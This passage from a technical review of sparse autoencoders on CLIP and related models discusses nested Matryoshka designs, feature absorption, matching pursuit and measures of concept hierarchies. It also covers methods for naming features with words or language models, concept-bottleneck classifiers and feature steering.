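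An SAE with *nested counts* learns to reconstruct each activation from its 64 strongest features, then from its 128 strongest, and so on, so no feature has a fixed place. Zaigrajew and colleagues designed this version and applied it to CLIP. Both designs are called "Matryoshka", after the Russian nesting dolls.

A *concept hierarchy* orders the things that features represent from general to specific. "Bird" is more general than "hen" because every hen is a bird but many birds are not hens.

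Neither kind of nesting guarantees a concept hierarchy. For example, a dictionary could have six features in the order hen, ruler, bird, tool, rooster, knife. Its first two, first four and all six features would form nested dictionaries, but the specific features "hen" and "ruler" would come before the general features "bird" and "tool".

Nested counts don't guarantee a general-to-specific order either. Suppose a photograph activates "hen" at 5, "bird" at 2 and "ruler" at 0.5. Keeping one feature leaves "hen", keeping two leaves "hen" and "bird", and keeping three adds "ruler". These sets are nested only because the features with the largest activations are kept first, which would be true even if the features were unrelated.

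Training can make a concept hierarchy more likely, depending on the data. Suppose each photograph's vector is the sum of a "bird" direction and either a "hen" or a "rooster" direction, where all three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. If hens and roosters are equally common, the single feature that best reconstructs the photographs points along 2 × bird + hen + rooster, so it is mostly a bird feature. If 95% of the photographs show hens, the best feature is about equal parts bird and hen, with almost no rooster, so the smallest dictionary would start with a hen feature.

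### Absorption

Sparsity can cause absorption, in which a general feature doesn't fire when a more specific one does. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear example in a small language model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 features, one feature fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names such as Lily and Sue. In an SAE with 1,000 features, the closest match didn't fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. Someone looking only at the general feature's activations would conclude that the model doesn't treat Lily as a female name.

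This happens because of the SAE's loss. Suppose the vector for a hen photograph is $b + h$, where $b$ and $h$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 for "bird" and "hen". An SAE can reconstruct it exactly with separate "bird" and "hen" features, each at strength 1, for a total of 2, or with one combined feature with direction $(b+h)/\sqrt{2}$ at strength $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The combined feature has the lower sparsity penalty, and in a TopK SAE it leaves room for another active feature, so the SAE uses it and the "bird" feature stays off for hens.

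Nested dictionaries work against this. Their loss adds up the errors from each part of the list:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m} \rVert_2^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes. The full loss also has a term to prevent dead features. If "bird" is in the smallest dictionary and the combined hen feature is not, the smallest dictionary has to reconstruct hens without the hen feature. Its squared error is 1 if "bird" fires and 2 if it doesn't. Silencing "bird" therefore raises the loss, even though the full dictionary could manage without it.

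Bussmann and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known tree of concepts, where a specific concept appeared only together with its general one. An ordinary SAE switched off the general feature whenever a specific one fired, while the nested SAE kept it on. They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 and looked for features that indicate a word's first letter. With an average of 40 active features, the absorption rate was 0.05 for nested SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. The BatchTopK SAE also spread each letter over about three features instead of one, a related problem called *feature splitting*.

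The nested SAE's drawbacks were that it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72% and took about 50% longer to train. Whether a word starts with a given letter is unambiguous, so first letters allow a much cleaner test than most visual concepts would.

### Nested counts on CLIP

For Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAE, let $\hat{x}_i$ be the reconstruction from the $k_i$ strongest features. The loss is

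$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \lVert x - \hat{x}_i \rVert_2^2, \qquad k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h.$$

The counts start at 64 and double until they approach the size of the full dictionary, which is the last level. With *uniform weighting*, every $\alpha_i$ is 1. With *reverse weighting*, $\alpha_i = h - i + 1$, which gives the sparsest reconstruction the largest weight. After training, one can keep any number of features or use every feature with a positive strength.

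This loss doesn't directly penalize absorption. In the hen example, if the reconstruction uses only the strongest feature, the combined feature reconstructs the photograph exactly, while "bird" or "hen" alone leaves an error of 1. Using few features therefore encourages absorption, as in a TopK SAE. Using many allows "bird" to fire on hens but doesn't require it.

These results are for CLIP ViT-L/14 on ImageNet, with 6,144 features. The number of active features is calculated from the share of zeros. Neighbour agreement measures how well the codes preserve which images are close to each other in CLIP's space, and higher is better.

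| SAE | Zeros | Active features | FVU | Neighbour agreement | Dead in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, weaker penalty | 55.3% | 2,746 | 0.002 | 0.822 | 0 |
| ReLU, stronger penalty | 64.9% | 2,157 | 0.004 | 0.781 | 0 |
| TopK, $k$ = 64 | 95.0% | 307 | 0.172 | 0.762 | 335 |
| TopK, $k$ = 256 | 90.0% | 614 | 0.011 | 0.874 | 296 |
| Nested counts, reverse weighting | 82.9% | 1,051 | 0.007 | 0.809 | 4 |
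| Nested counts, uniform weighting | 74.8% | 1,548 | 0.002 | 0.848 | 22 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues conclude that their SAE achieves the best trade-off yet between sparsity and error. It does beat these two ReLU SAEs, since with uniform weighting it is sparser than both and its error is no higher.

The comparison with TopK is less clear. The TopK SAE with $k$ = 256 is sparser than either version with nested counts, has only slightly more error, and preserves neighbours best. Reverse weighting lowers the error from 0.011 to 0.007 but uses about 70% more features. Nested counts therefore add good trade-offs at lower error, but they don't replace TopK.

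TopK's dead features are a disadvantage, but perhaps an avoidable one, because the team didn't use any method to revive them, such as Gao and colleagues' extra loss term.

### The missing zeros

The published zero rates for TopK are too low if the SAEs applied the TopK step. Keeping 64 of 6,144 features gives at least 99.0% zeros, and keeping 256 gives at least 95.8%, but the published figures are 95.0% and 90.0%. The researchers probably dropped the TopK step when they scored the SAEs and kept every positive activation.

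The counts of dead features support this. In the widest dictionary, with 24,576 features, the TopK SAE with $k$ = 256 had 6,590 dead features in training but only 91 on ImageNet. We would expect this drop if many features were positive but too weak to rank in the top 256. Grandien and colleagues also note that a TopK SAE can have more than $k$ positive strengths before the cut-off.

If so, TopK looks less sparse in the table than it is in normal use. Its error with the usual cut-off could be higher or lower than the table shows, because the extra features were not trained to work alongside the top $k$.

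Grandien and colleagues provide a fairer comparison. They trained several kinds of SAE on CLIP and kept exactly 64 features per image in each. The FVU was 0.110 for TopK, 0.112 for nested counts and 0.107 for nested dictionaries. Nested counts have no advantage at 64 features, but the SAE that used them was also trained to work with more features, while the other two were trained only for 64.

Nested counts look better with wider dictionaries, partly because sparsity is measured as the share of features that are zero. With reverse weighting, that share rises from 82.9% with 6,144 features to 92.7% with 24,576, even though the number of active features per image also rises, from about 1,050 to about 1,790. The error (FVU) falls from 0.007 to 0.003. With 24,576 features, TopK with $k$ = 256 has an FVU of 0.032 and about 1,430 active features in the published scoring. Nested counts therefore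 have about a tenth of the error with a quarter more active features, which is their strongest result against TopK.

SAEs trained on images also differ in how well they reconstruct captions. SAEs with nested counts have a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU, lower is better) of 0.060 with reverse weighting and 0.026 with uniform weighting, compared with 0.366 for TopK with $k$ = 256. But the two ReLU SAEs in the table have FVUs of 0.035 and 0.041, so nesting isn't necessary for good transfer.

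### Progressive recovery

Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested whether their SAE had learned a hierarchy. They kept only the strongest few features in each image's codes and measured how the reconstruction improved as they added more. TopK SAEs trained with $k$ = 32 or 64 stopped improving soon after $k$ features. ReLU SAEs kept improving but did worse with only a few features. The SAE with nested counts was slightly worse than TopK with $k$ = 32 when using the fewest features, then overtook it and continued to improve.

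This is useful because one SAE can give both short and long descriptions of an image, but it is weak evidence of a concept hierarchy. The test ranks features by strength, and the SAE's loss trains it to reconstruct well from its k strongest features, for many values of k. In the earlier example with hen at 5, bird at 2 and ruler at 0.5, the reconstruction could improve with each added feature even though hen, the more specific concept, comes before bird, and ruler is unrelated to both.

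### Picking features one at a time

Most SAEs compute all their strengths in one step. The matching-pursuit SAEs mentioned earlier instead pick features one after another, using a method from signal processing that Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) adapted in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. The encoder starts with the activation minus the SAE's offset, which is the first *residual* $r$. It finds the feature $j$ whose direction $d_j$ has the largest inner product with $r$, adds that inner product to the feature's strength, and subtracts the feature's contribution:

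$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j.$$

It then repeats this with what remains. Since $d_j$ has length 1, the new residual is perpendicular to the feature just picked.

The three directions at 120 degrees from the opening section show how this can help. For the input $d_1 + d_2$, the one-step encoder gave strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 instead of 1, 1 and 0. Matching pursuit gets closer with each step:

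| Step | Feature picked | Strength added | Strengths so far | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5, 0.75, 0 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.875, 0.75, 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.1875 | 0.875, 0.9375, 0 | 0.01 |

The encoder returns to feature 1 at step 3 because removing feature 2 made the residual overlap with feature 1 again. The method guarantees only that the residual is perpendicular to the latest feature, but Costa and colleagues found that it is often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too.

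They connect this to hierarchy through *conditional orthogonality*, which means that concepts at different levels, such as "bird" and "hen", have perpendicular directions, while concepts at the same level, such as "hen" and "rooster", may overlap. After the encoder removes the "bird" part, the residual contains only what distinguishes this bird from others.

Costa and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial tree of 20 concepts and varied how much concepts at the same level overlapped. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Nested dictionaries sometimes avoided it, but made related specific features point away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered the true directions when the overlap was 0 or 0.3, and partly recovered them at 0.6. At 0.9, every method did badly. The artificial concepts were conditionally orthogonal by design, so the test favours matching pursuit, which is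 based on that assumption.

On CLIP and three other vision models, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same sparsity. Adding features after training never increases their error, because each step removes part of the residual. In Grandien and colleagues' comparison with 64 features, the fraction of variance unexplained on CLIP was 0.061 for matching pursuit, a little over half that of TopK.

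Matching pursuit can still produce absorption. If the dictionary contains both $b$ and the combined direction $(b+h)/\sqrt{2}$, their inner products with the hen photograph are 1 and 1.41. The encoder picks the combined feature first, which leaves nothing to reconstruct, so the "bird" feature does not fire. Grandien and colleagues could not build any hierarchy from matching pursuit's CLIP features by linking those that fire together, probably for this kind of reason. Linking features with similar directions did produce a hierarchy, but in 97% of the links the supposedly general feature was no less specific than the other. An SAE can therefore reconstruct CLIP activations very well without giving a usable hierarchy.

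### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Earlier studies mostly supported their claims about hierarchy with selected examples or their own measures. Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements and a way to measure each. They call the general feature in a link the *parent* and the specific one the *child*. A child can be a kind of the parent concept, as a hen is a kind of bird, or an aspect of it, as a racket is an aspect of tennis.

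| Requirement | Measure |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | The MonoSemanticity score |
| Hierarchical abstractness | How often the parent has a lower MonoSemanticity score than the child |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the top images of one parent's children are to each other |
| Activation implication | How often the parent fires when the child does |
| Activation dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both fire |
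| Frequent refinement | How often at least one child fires when the parent does |
| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child, on images where some child fires |

The first measure concerns single features, the next two concern the structure of the hierarchy, and the other four concern how parent and child features behave on the same image. This behavior matters when using the hierarchy to interpret or steer a model. For example, switching off "tennis" would be unreliable if that feature were already inactive on most pictures of rackets.

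Most SAEs don't come with a list of parent and child features, so the researchers had to infer one. They ran each SAE on 500,000 captioned web images and linked two features if the general one was active for at least 90% of the specific one's activity, weighted by activation strength. They removed features with too many children, because a feature that fires on nearly every image would pass this test as the parent of almost every other feature. They also removed very small groups, which were often noise. They measured the requirements on another 500,000 images.

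Because of the 90% rule, every link starts with a high activation implication, so a good score on that measure is weak evidence that the SAE is good. The rule also excludes the worst cases of absorption. If "bird" never fires on hens, the method doesn't link "bird" to "hen", which makes the hierarchy smaller but doesn't lower the score.

The team checked the structural measures by applying them to ImageNet's human-made hierarchy, using class labels in place of features. The more general class had the lower MonoSemanticity score in 94% of links, compared with 50% expected by chance. The team had no similar check for the measures of joint activity.

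### Which SAEs produce one

The researchers compared six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 features, on CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4, a Google model that reads both images and text. Two kinds are new here. One divides the dictionary into separate groups with different sparsity penalties. The other has a built-in hierarchy of 361 parents with 16 children each. The table gives the number of features in each hierarchy, averaged over three training runs, and for CLIP also the number at the third level or deeper:

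| SAE | CLIP | DINOv2 | Gemma 4 | CLIP, third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 833 | 854 | 80 |
| Separate groups | 974 | 465 | 1,096 | 3 |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 428 | 639 | 2 |
| Nested counts | 3,341 | 1,976 | 2,905 | 1,147 |
| Built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 6,137 | 6,137 | 0 |

Ordinary TopK does surprisingly well for a method that isn't designed to learn a hierarchy. About a third of its features on CLIP fit into one, and parent features are usually more general than their children. Its weakness is that parents often fire without any of their children, and the activation strengths of parents and children are poorly related. Dividing the features into separate groups doesn't help and often makes the scores slightly worse.

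Nested dictionaries improve the joint activity of parent and child features, but on CLIP the parents are no more general than the children, and the features' MonoSemanticity scores are close to chance. This is disappointing, because the same design nearly eliminated absorption in Gemma 2. The first-letter test used there measured only whether a known general feature stayed active, not whether the features as a whole formed a sensible order.

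SAEs with nested counts have the best overall results. Their parent and child features fire together more often than in the other SAEs, and only they have many features below the second level of the hierarchy.

In the built-in hierarchy, parents and children fire together because the design requires it, but the children often don't represent anything recognisable. In one example, the parent represents kitchens and living rooms, while the images that activate one of its children most strongly have no visible theme. The parent is more specific than the child in nearly every link.

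The methods rank similarly on all three image encoders, which Grandien and colleagues take as strong evidence that the problems come mainly from how SAEs learn. The encoder still affects the size of the hierarchy. For instance, the TopK hierarchy is less than half as large on DINOv2 as on CLIP.

The nested-count hierarchy may have fewer meaningful levels than it appears to. If one feature fires on 100 images and another fires on 85 of those and no others, the method makes the first the parent of the second, even if both represent the same concept. Grandien and colleagues found that about 1,700 of the nested-count features on CLIP, about half of the hierarchy, overlap heavily with another child of the same parent, so that the two fire together on more than half of the images where either fires. Features become clearly more specific between the first and second levels but hardly at all below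 that, so the evidence for two meaningful levels is much stronger than the evidence for five or six.

### Hard and soft absorption

Grandien and colleagues distinguish *hard* absorption, where the parent feature does not activate when the child does, from *soft* absorption, where the parent still activates but weakens as the child gets stronger. Suppose "hen" has strengths of 1, 2 and 3 on three photographs, and "bird" has strengths of 3, 2 and 1. "Bird" activates every time, so activation implication is perfect, but the conditional correlation is −1. Someone who used the strength of "bird" to measure the evidence for a bird would wrongly rank the clearest picture of a hen last.

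For every SAE with a hierarchy, the conditional correlation is positive on average but negative for a substantial number of parent features. Both Matryoshka designs reduce hard absorption more than soft absorption.

A negative correlation isn't always a fault in the SAE. In vectors of fixed length, such as CLIP's final embeddings, a larger "hen" component leaves less room for the others, including "bird". Fixed length can't be the whole explanation, since the trends were similar in Gemma 4's residual stream, where vectors can vary in length. A child feature can also reasonably be stronger than its parent. For example, Grandien and colleagues note that a model may be surer that it sees an egg than that the egg came from a chicken. They therefore judge the measures by averages over many images.

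They suggest that reducing both kinds of absorption may require SAEs that are less sparse. In the hen example, this would mean accepting two active features where one would be enough.

### Swimming pools and billiards tables

The "pool" feature mentioned earlier is a parent in the SAE with nested counts. Its children are features for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards, and the billiards feature has two children of its own. Swimming pools and billiards tables share a word rather than a more general visual concept, but this arrangement could still score well on all the measures of joint activity, since the parent can fire whenever a child does and strengthen along with it. It could also pass the test of abstractness, because pictures of water and billiards tables together are more varied than pictures of either alone.

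Sibling similarity may not reveal the problem either. Its baseline is 0.61 for TopK features on CLIP and 0.03 for those on DINOv2, which suggests that the researchers measure similarity with the same encoder whose activations the SAE was trained on. If CLIP places the two kinds of pool close together, their similarity score will also be high.

Other groups fail more obviously. One parent feature responds mainly to birds flying against the sky, but its children include features for the moon and for plants, apparently because all of these appear in similar pictures. Grandien and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the images as well as the scores.

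### How captions pass a hierarchy to text

CLIP's training loss doesn't mention hierarchies, so it is not obvious that its vectors should contain one. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, investigated this without SAEs. They used the tree of concepts in WordNet, a database of English words, and averaged CLIP's vectors for all ImageNet photographs under each concept. In a good hierarchy, "dog" should be closer to "labrador" than to anything on another branch, such as "cat":

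$$\cos(\text{dog}, \text{labrador}) > \cos(\text{dog}, \text{cat}).$$

For each concept, they counted the percentage of concepts on other branches that break this rule. They ignored outliers among the concept's descendants.

The average for a branch resembles the concepts below it partly because it contains their photographs, whatever the tree. The researchers therefore repeated the test with shuffled trees:

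| Image vectors | Violations, real tree | Violations, shuffled tree |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5% | 51.0% |
| CLIP before training | 27.9% | 56.8% |
| CLIP after training | 3.0% | 32.9% |
| Random vectors | 76.0% | 76.3% |

Some of the hierarchy is already present in the pixels, perhaps because related things tend to look alike, and training makes it much clearer. Text vectors, by contrast, have many violations of the hierarchy before training and few afterwards, so CLIP has to learn their hierarchy.

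Nguyen and colleagues explain this through captions. People may caption a photograph of a labrador "labrador", "dog" or "animal". Training pulls the text vector for "labrador" towards labradors and the vector for "dog" towards the average of all the dogs that people describe in this way. The text vectors then take on much the same arrangement as the images. In a simplified version of CLIP's loss, the best text vector for concept $k$ points approximately along

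$$\mu_k - \xi_k\,\mu_{\text{root}},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the typical image vector for the concept, $\mu_{\text{root}}$ is the average over all images, and $\xi_k$ depends on how common the caption is. From this they prove that each concept's percentage of violations in text is at most the percentage of violations and near-violations in images.

The proof holds the image vectors fixed and treats each text vector as a free set of numbers, whereas CLIP trains two encoders together. It also assumes that captions such as "dog" cover all breeds equally, and that images of the same concept differ little enough. For the type of loss CLIP uses, it also requires a strong penalty on long text vectors. In experiments on artificial data, the hierarchy passed to text even with a much weaker penalty. Shuffling which images had the general captions substantially increased violations of the hierarchy in text,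 as the explanation predicts.

This makes it less likely that SAEs struggle simply because CLIP has no hierarchy to find. But the result concerns averages over many photographs, and it doesn't show that CLIP has a "dog" direction separate from those for each breed. If "dog" is only the average of its breeds, an SAE could describe every dog photograph with breed features alone.

The same mechanism may also explain the "pool" feature. The word appears in captions for both swimming pools and billiards tables, so training would pull its text vector towards both. In the real CLIP, where the image encoder is trained too, both kinds of image could also be pulled towards that text vector. WordNet lists the different meanings of a word separately, so a comparison with its tree could detect this kind of mistake, which measures based on CLIP's own similarities might miss.

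## Giving features names

An SAE's features come without names, and there are too many to name by hand. Naming them is easier in CLIP than in most vision models, because CLIP's text encoder places words in the same space as the features' decoder directions.

### The nearest word

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, took the 20,000 most common English words and encoded each with CLIP's text encoder $T$. Each feature then got the word whose vector is most similar to its decoder direction $d_j$:

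$$\text{name}_j = \arg\max_{v} \cos\left(d_j, T(v)\right).$$

The paper prints "arg min", which would pick the least similar word. The SAE had 8,192 features and was trained only on image vectors, yet many of the names fit well, including "turquoise", "striped" and "sunglasses". A feature named "asleep" fires on sleeping animals of different species.

The formula returns a word even when none fits. Two features were named "bridge". When the researchers added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each feature got one of these more exact names. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of those types. Someone who saw only these names would have no reason to doubt them.

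In a user study, 22 people looked at the top images of 15 features and 9 of CLIP's own neurons. They rated the features as more consistent and better named than the neurons. Features whose directions were less similar to their assigned words were rated less consistent, so this similarity is some guide to whether a feature has a clear concept. The study included only five features in each of three similarity bands, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the dictionary has a good name.

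### A classifier built from named features

Rao and colleagues used the named features to build a *concept bottleneck*, a classifier that represents an image as a set of concepts and predicts its class from those concepts alone. The score for a class is a weighted sum of feature strengths, so one can list how much each feature contributed. In one example, high strengths for "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the prediction "ball pit".

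With CLIP ViT-B/16, the bottleneck is nearly as accurate as a linear classifier trained on CLIP's own image vectors:

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Concept bottleneck | Linear classifier on CLIP's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.6% | 79.5% | 80.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 41.2% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.7% | 82.1% | 83.1% |

This shows that the SAE's codes keep most of the information needed for these tasks, but it isn't evidence that the names are right. The classifier uses only the strengths, so shuffling the names wouldn't change any figure in the table. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) discusses a related problem called *information leakage*, where a concept's score carries information about the class beyond what the concept means. It cites earlier work in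 which bottlenecks built on random words were about as accurate as those built on real concepts.

Rao and colleagues also tested the names on Waterbirds. They trained a bottleneck on pictures in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, and kept five features per class. Those for land birds were "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and the meaningless "clic". Those for water birds were "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then removed every feature whose name wasn't a bird. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% on land birds over water and from 57.5% to 71.3% on water birds over land, and fell by less than two points on birds in their usual setting. This is the effect one would expect if the names described the features correctly.

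### Starting from the words

SpLiCE, a method from Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, works in the opposite order. It needs no SAE and no training. Its dictionary is a fixed matrix $C$ of CLIP text vectors for 10,000 words and 5,000 two-word phrases that are common in web captions. For an image vector $x$, it looks for a few non-negative weights $w$ that rebuild the image from words:

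$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \lVert Cw - x\rVert_2^2 + 2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1.$$

The researchers first subtract the average image vector from each image vector and the average word vector from each word vector, which removes the constant part of the modality gap. They set $\lambda$ so that each image gets 5 to 20 words. They don't allow negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

Running SpLiCE on a whole dataset can reveal content that the labels omit. In CIFAR-100's pictures of women, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts. The researchers checked the 600 pictures by hand and found that at least 70 showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed.

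Zero-shot accuracy with the rebuilt vectors stays close to CLIP's own, but the rebuilt vectors are often no more similar to the originals than vectors rebuilt from a random dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is not semantic. Some of it could also be visual content that has no short name. The list lacked many ImageNet classes, such as "red-breasted merganser", and adding the class names raised accuracy significantly.

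SpLiCE can only approximate a concept that isn't on its word list. It describes ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, accurately enough, as a mixture of "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". An SAE could have a feature for exactly that breed, but the nearest-word method might name it "poodle". SpLiCE's words have known vectors, so the uncertainty is in their weights. A word can get a positive weight because it helps reconstruct the image's vector, not because the thing it names is in the picture. An SAE is limited by its training images rather than by a word list. The one in *Discover-then-Name* was trained on about three million web images and has no features for details such as parts of a bird's body.

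### 140 names for 6,144 features

Zaigrajew and colleagues used the nearest-word method on their SAEs with nested counts, but added three rules to reject weak names. The similarity must be above 0.42 and at least twice the runner-up's, and only the best match counts. In the SAE with 6,144 features and reverse weighting, 140 features (2.3%) passed all three.

One of them is feature 3552, "smile", with a similarity of 0.59. To pass the second rule, its runner-up must be below 0.295. The images that activate the feature most show people smiling, and the top captions include "portrait of a smiling boy" and "man smiling to the camera". The SAE was trained only on images, so the captions test whether the name carries over to text.

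A similarity of 0.59 is high for this method. In 768 dimensions, a random direction would have a similarity of only about 0.15 to the closest of tens of thousands of evenly spread words. But only 0.59² ≈ 35% of the direction's squared length lies along the embedding of "smile". The rest could be visual detail that the word doesn't capture, or something that often accompanies smiles, such as posing for a portrait. The top examples can't rule this out, and they don't show how the feature behaves when it fires weakly.

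The number of valid names varies a lot between SAEs of the same size on the same CLIP model. A TopK SAE with $k$ = 64 has 238, while a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty has 8. Widening the SAE with nested counts to 24,576 features lowers the number from 140 to 121. The count depends heavily on the SAE and the rules, so it doesn't measure how many concepts CLIP has.

### The other 98%

The published counts give a rough idea of how many features each criterion removes. Apparently 1,628 features are the best match for at least one word, 237 of these have a match score above 0.42, and 140 of those also pass the runner-up rule.

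The paper doesn't make entirely clear what the runner-up rule compares. It describes the rule as comparing two words for the same feature, but that would reject most common concepts, because the list contains variants such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", which CLIP probably places close together. For the rejected name "6", however, the paper gives the similarities of the two *features* closest to that word, 0.40 and 0.17. If the counts used this second version, a concept would lose its name whenever two features represented it about equally well. That would help explain why wider SAEs, which have more room to split a concept, yield fewer names.

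Some of the unnamed features probably have no clear concept, as the user study for *Discover-then-Name* suggests.

Other features have a concept that people can recognise, but no single word in the list describes it. The two rejected examples that Zaigrajew and colleagues show both seem to be of this kind. The captions that most activate the "6" feature mention a 60th anniversary, a 75th anniversary, a fifth day and "sixty three", so it seems to respond to numbers in general. Another feature, from a wider SAE, is about equally close to "hl", "hri" and "hig". Its top captions are full of words starting with h, such as "hawk", "habitat" and "harbour".

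The threshold probably also rejects some correct names. The researchers centred images and text separately, so the constant part of the modality gap shouldn't matter much. But if the similarities for correct names are spread around 0.489, the value Lee and colleagues measured between image and text directions for the same object, a threshold of 0.42 will reject many of them. The comparison is rough because Lee and colleagues used a different CLIP model and compared two SAE directions instead of a direction and a word.

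The SAE subtracts an offset from its inputs, and the scale of the similarities depends on whether the same offset is subtracted from the word vectors. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted it, even the highest similarities were only about 0.15 to 0.2, and no match would have passed the cut-off. They kept the offset in, which raised correct matches to about 0.5. More than 95% of words kept the same best feature either way, so the ranking is much more trustworthy than the cut-off.

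The 2.3% is best read as the share of features with an unusually clear one-word name. Showing people a random sample of the rejected features could reveal how many fit each of these explanations.

### Names from language models

A feature that responds to text can be named after the words that activate it most, without using its decoder direction. Qin and colleagues named the features of their sparse CLIP this way, after running 98,619 words through the model. The method suits their model because most of its features respond to both images and text, but it would fail for the many SAE features that respond only to images.

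Another option is to show a feature's top images to a multimodal language model, which can answer with a phrase and needs no word list. This is useful in specialised fields. *MedSAE* (2025) used Google's MedGemma to summarise the images because a reliable medical vocabulary was difficult to build. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), GPT-5.5 receives 25 images per feature and describes what they share.

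More context can help the language model name features. An early pipeline, from *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), used each feature's top five images and blacked out every patch where the feature was inactive. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, added the question and answer that came with each image in their dataset. To check the names, they used CLIP to rank them all against each feature's images. The right name came first in 45% of cases, compared with 15% for the earlier pipeline.

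However, the new method gave only 470 of the 5,000 features a visual name, while the old one named 1,391. If the rates apply to these counts, both methods have about 210 names that ranked first. The new method's test was also easier, because each name was ranked against fewer others. The new method may therefore be better mainly at withholding doubtful names, which is still useful. The check reused the images that had produced the names, so it can't show whether a name predicts which other images activate the feature.

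To name a feature, De Santis and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ten images that activate it and ten that don't. They chose five of the second ten for their similarity to the activating images. If the activating images show hens on grass and the others include ducks on grass, "grass" isn't a plausible name.

They still treat each name only as a hypothesis. They have GPT-4.1 mark whether the named concept is present in about 1,000 images, then train a new detector on those answers instead of using the SAE's activation strengths in a bottleneck. The detector follows the name more closely than the original feature might, but it can also learn GPT-4.1's mistakes.

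### Testing a name on new images

*CoSy* (2024) introduced a test of names that doesn't need labelled photographs. An image generator makes pictures from a unit's name, and the test compares how strongly the unit responds to them and to ordinary photographs. *LINE* (2026), which uses a language model to improve names over several rounds, describes the test's main score as the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random control photograph. The score is about 0.5 for a useless name and 1 for a perfect name.

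This test can miss names that are too narrow. Suppose a feature fires equally on all birds but is named "hen". If 6% of the control photographs show birds, the generated hens activate the feature more strongly than the other 94% do and tie with the birds, so the name scores 0.94 + 0.06/2 = 0.97. A name that is too broad is easier to catch, because a labrador feature named "dog" would stay off for many of the generated dogs.

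Labelled photographs can reveal both mistakes. *ConceptScope* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.72 for SAE features used as detectors of visual attributes. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases detected, so firing on ducks would lower the "hen" feature's score. But this test only works for attributes that someone has already labelled.

More thorough tests change one thing at a time, for example by editing an object's colour to see whether a feature follows colour or shape. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) consider this impractical for a whole dictionary. They first select the few dozen features a task needs and suggest naming only those, with a person checking the results. They also point out that a classifier can be unsound even when its features are named correctly, because it may rely on a feature that is only accidentally related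 to the task.

### Searching with a named feature

Researchers can adjust an image search by changing named features. Zaigrajew and colleagues took a photograph of an Irish police vehicle, raised its "germany" feature from 0.3 to 20 and then 30, decoded the result and looked for the nearest ImageNet images. The original photograph stayed first, but the second result changed from a British police vehicle to a German one.

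These settings are extreme, since the researchers counted only 21 cases across ImageNet's 50,000 validation images in which a feature of this SAE exceeded 15. The decoded vector moved further from the original as the strength rose, so a search with too high a setting can lose the rest of the picture's content.

One successful search is also weak evidence. Lee and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by steering COCO images towards target concepts such as "elephant" and checking whether the retrieved images contained those concepts. Steering worked better with their matched pair of SAEs than with SAEs shared between images and text.

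### Beards, glasses and blonde hair

Zaigrajew and colleagues also used named features to study a classifier. They trained a single linear layer on CLIP's vectors to tell women from men in CelebA portraits, with an F1 score of about 0.99. The classifier tended to label portraits with a strong "bearded" feature as male and those with a strong "blonde" feature as female, while "glasses" had a modest association with male. They then raised each feature in one portrait of a woman and one of a man. The predicted probabilities moved in the same directions as these associations and eventually levelled off.

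Unlike the correlations, the edits show that the classifier responds to these directions. But for a linear classifier this takes no portraits to find out. If its weights are $u$, raising feature $j$ by $\Delta$ changes the score, before its conversion to a probability, by

$$\Delta\,(u \cdot d_j),$$

which is the same for every face. The second portrait therefore adds little. The levelling off is also weak evidence of how strong an association is, because probabilities must level off somewhere as the score grows. If the edited vector is scaled back to its usual length, the plateau mostly reflects what the classifier makes of the feature's direction alone, which is unlike any real portrait.

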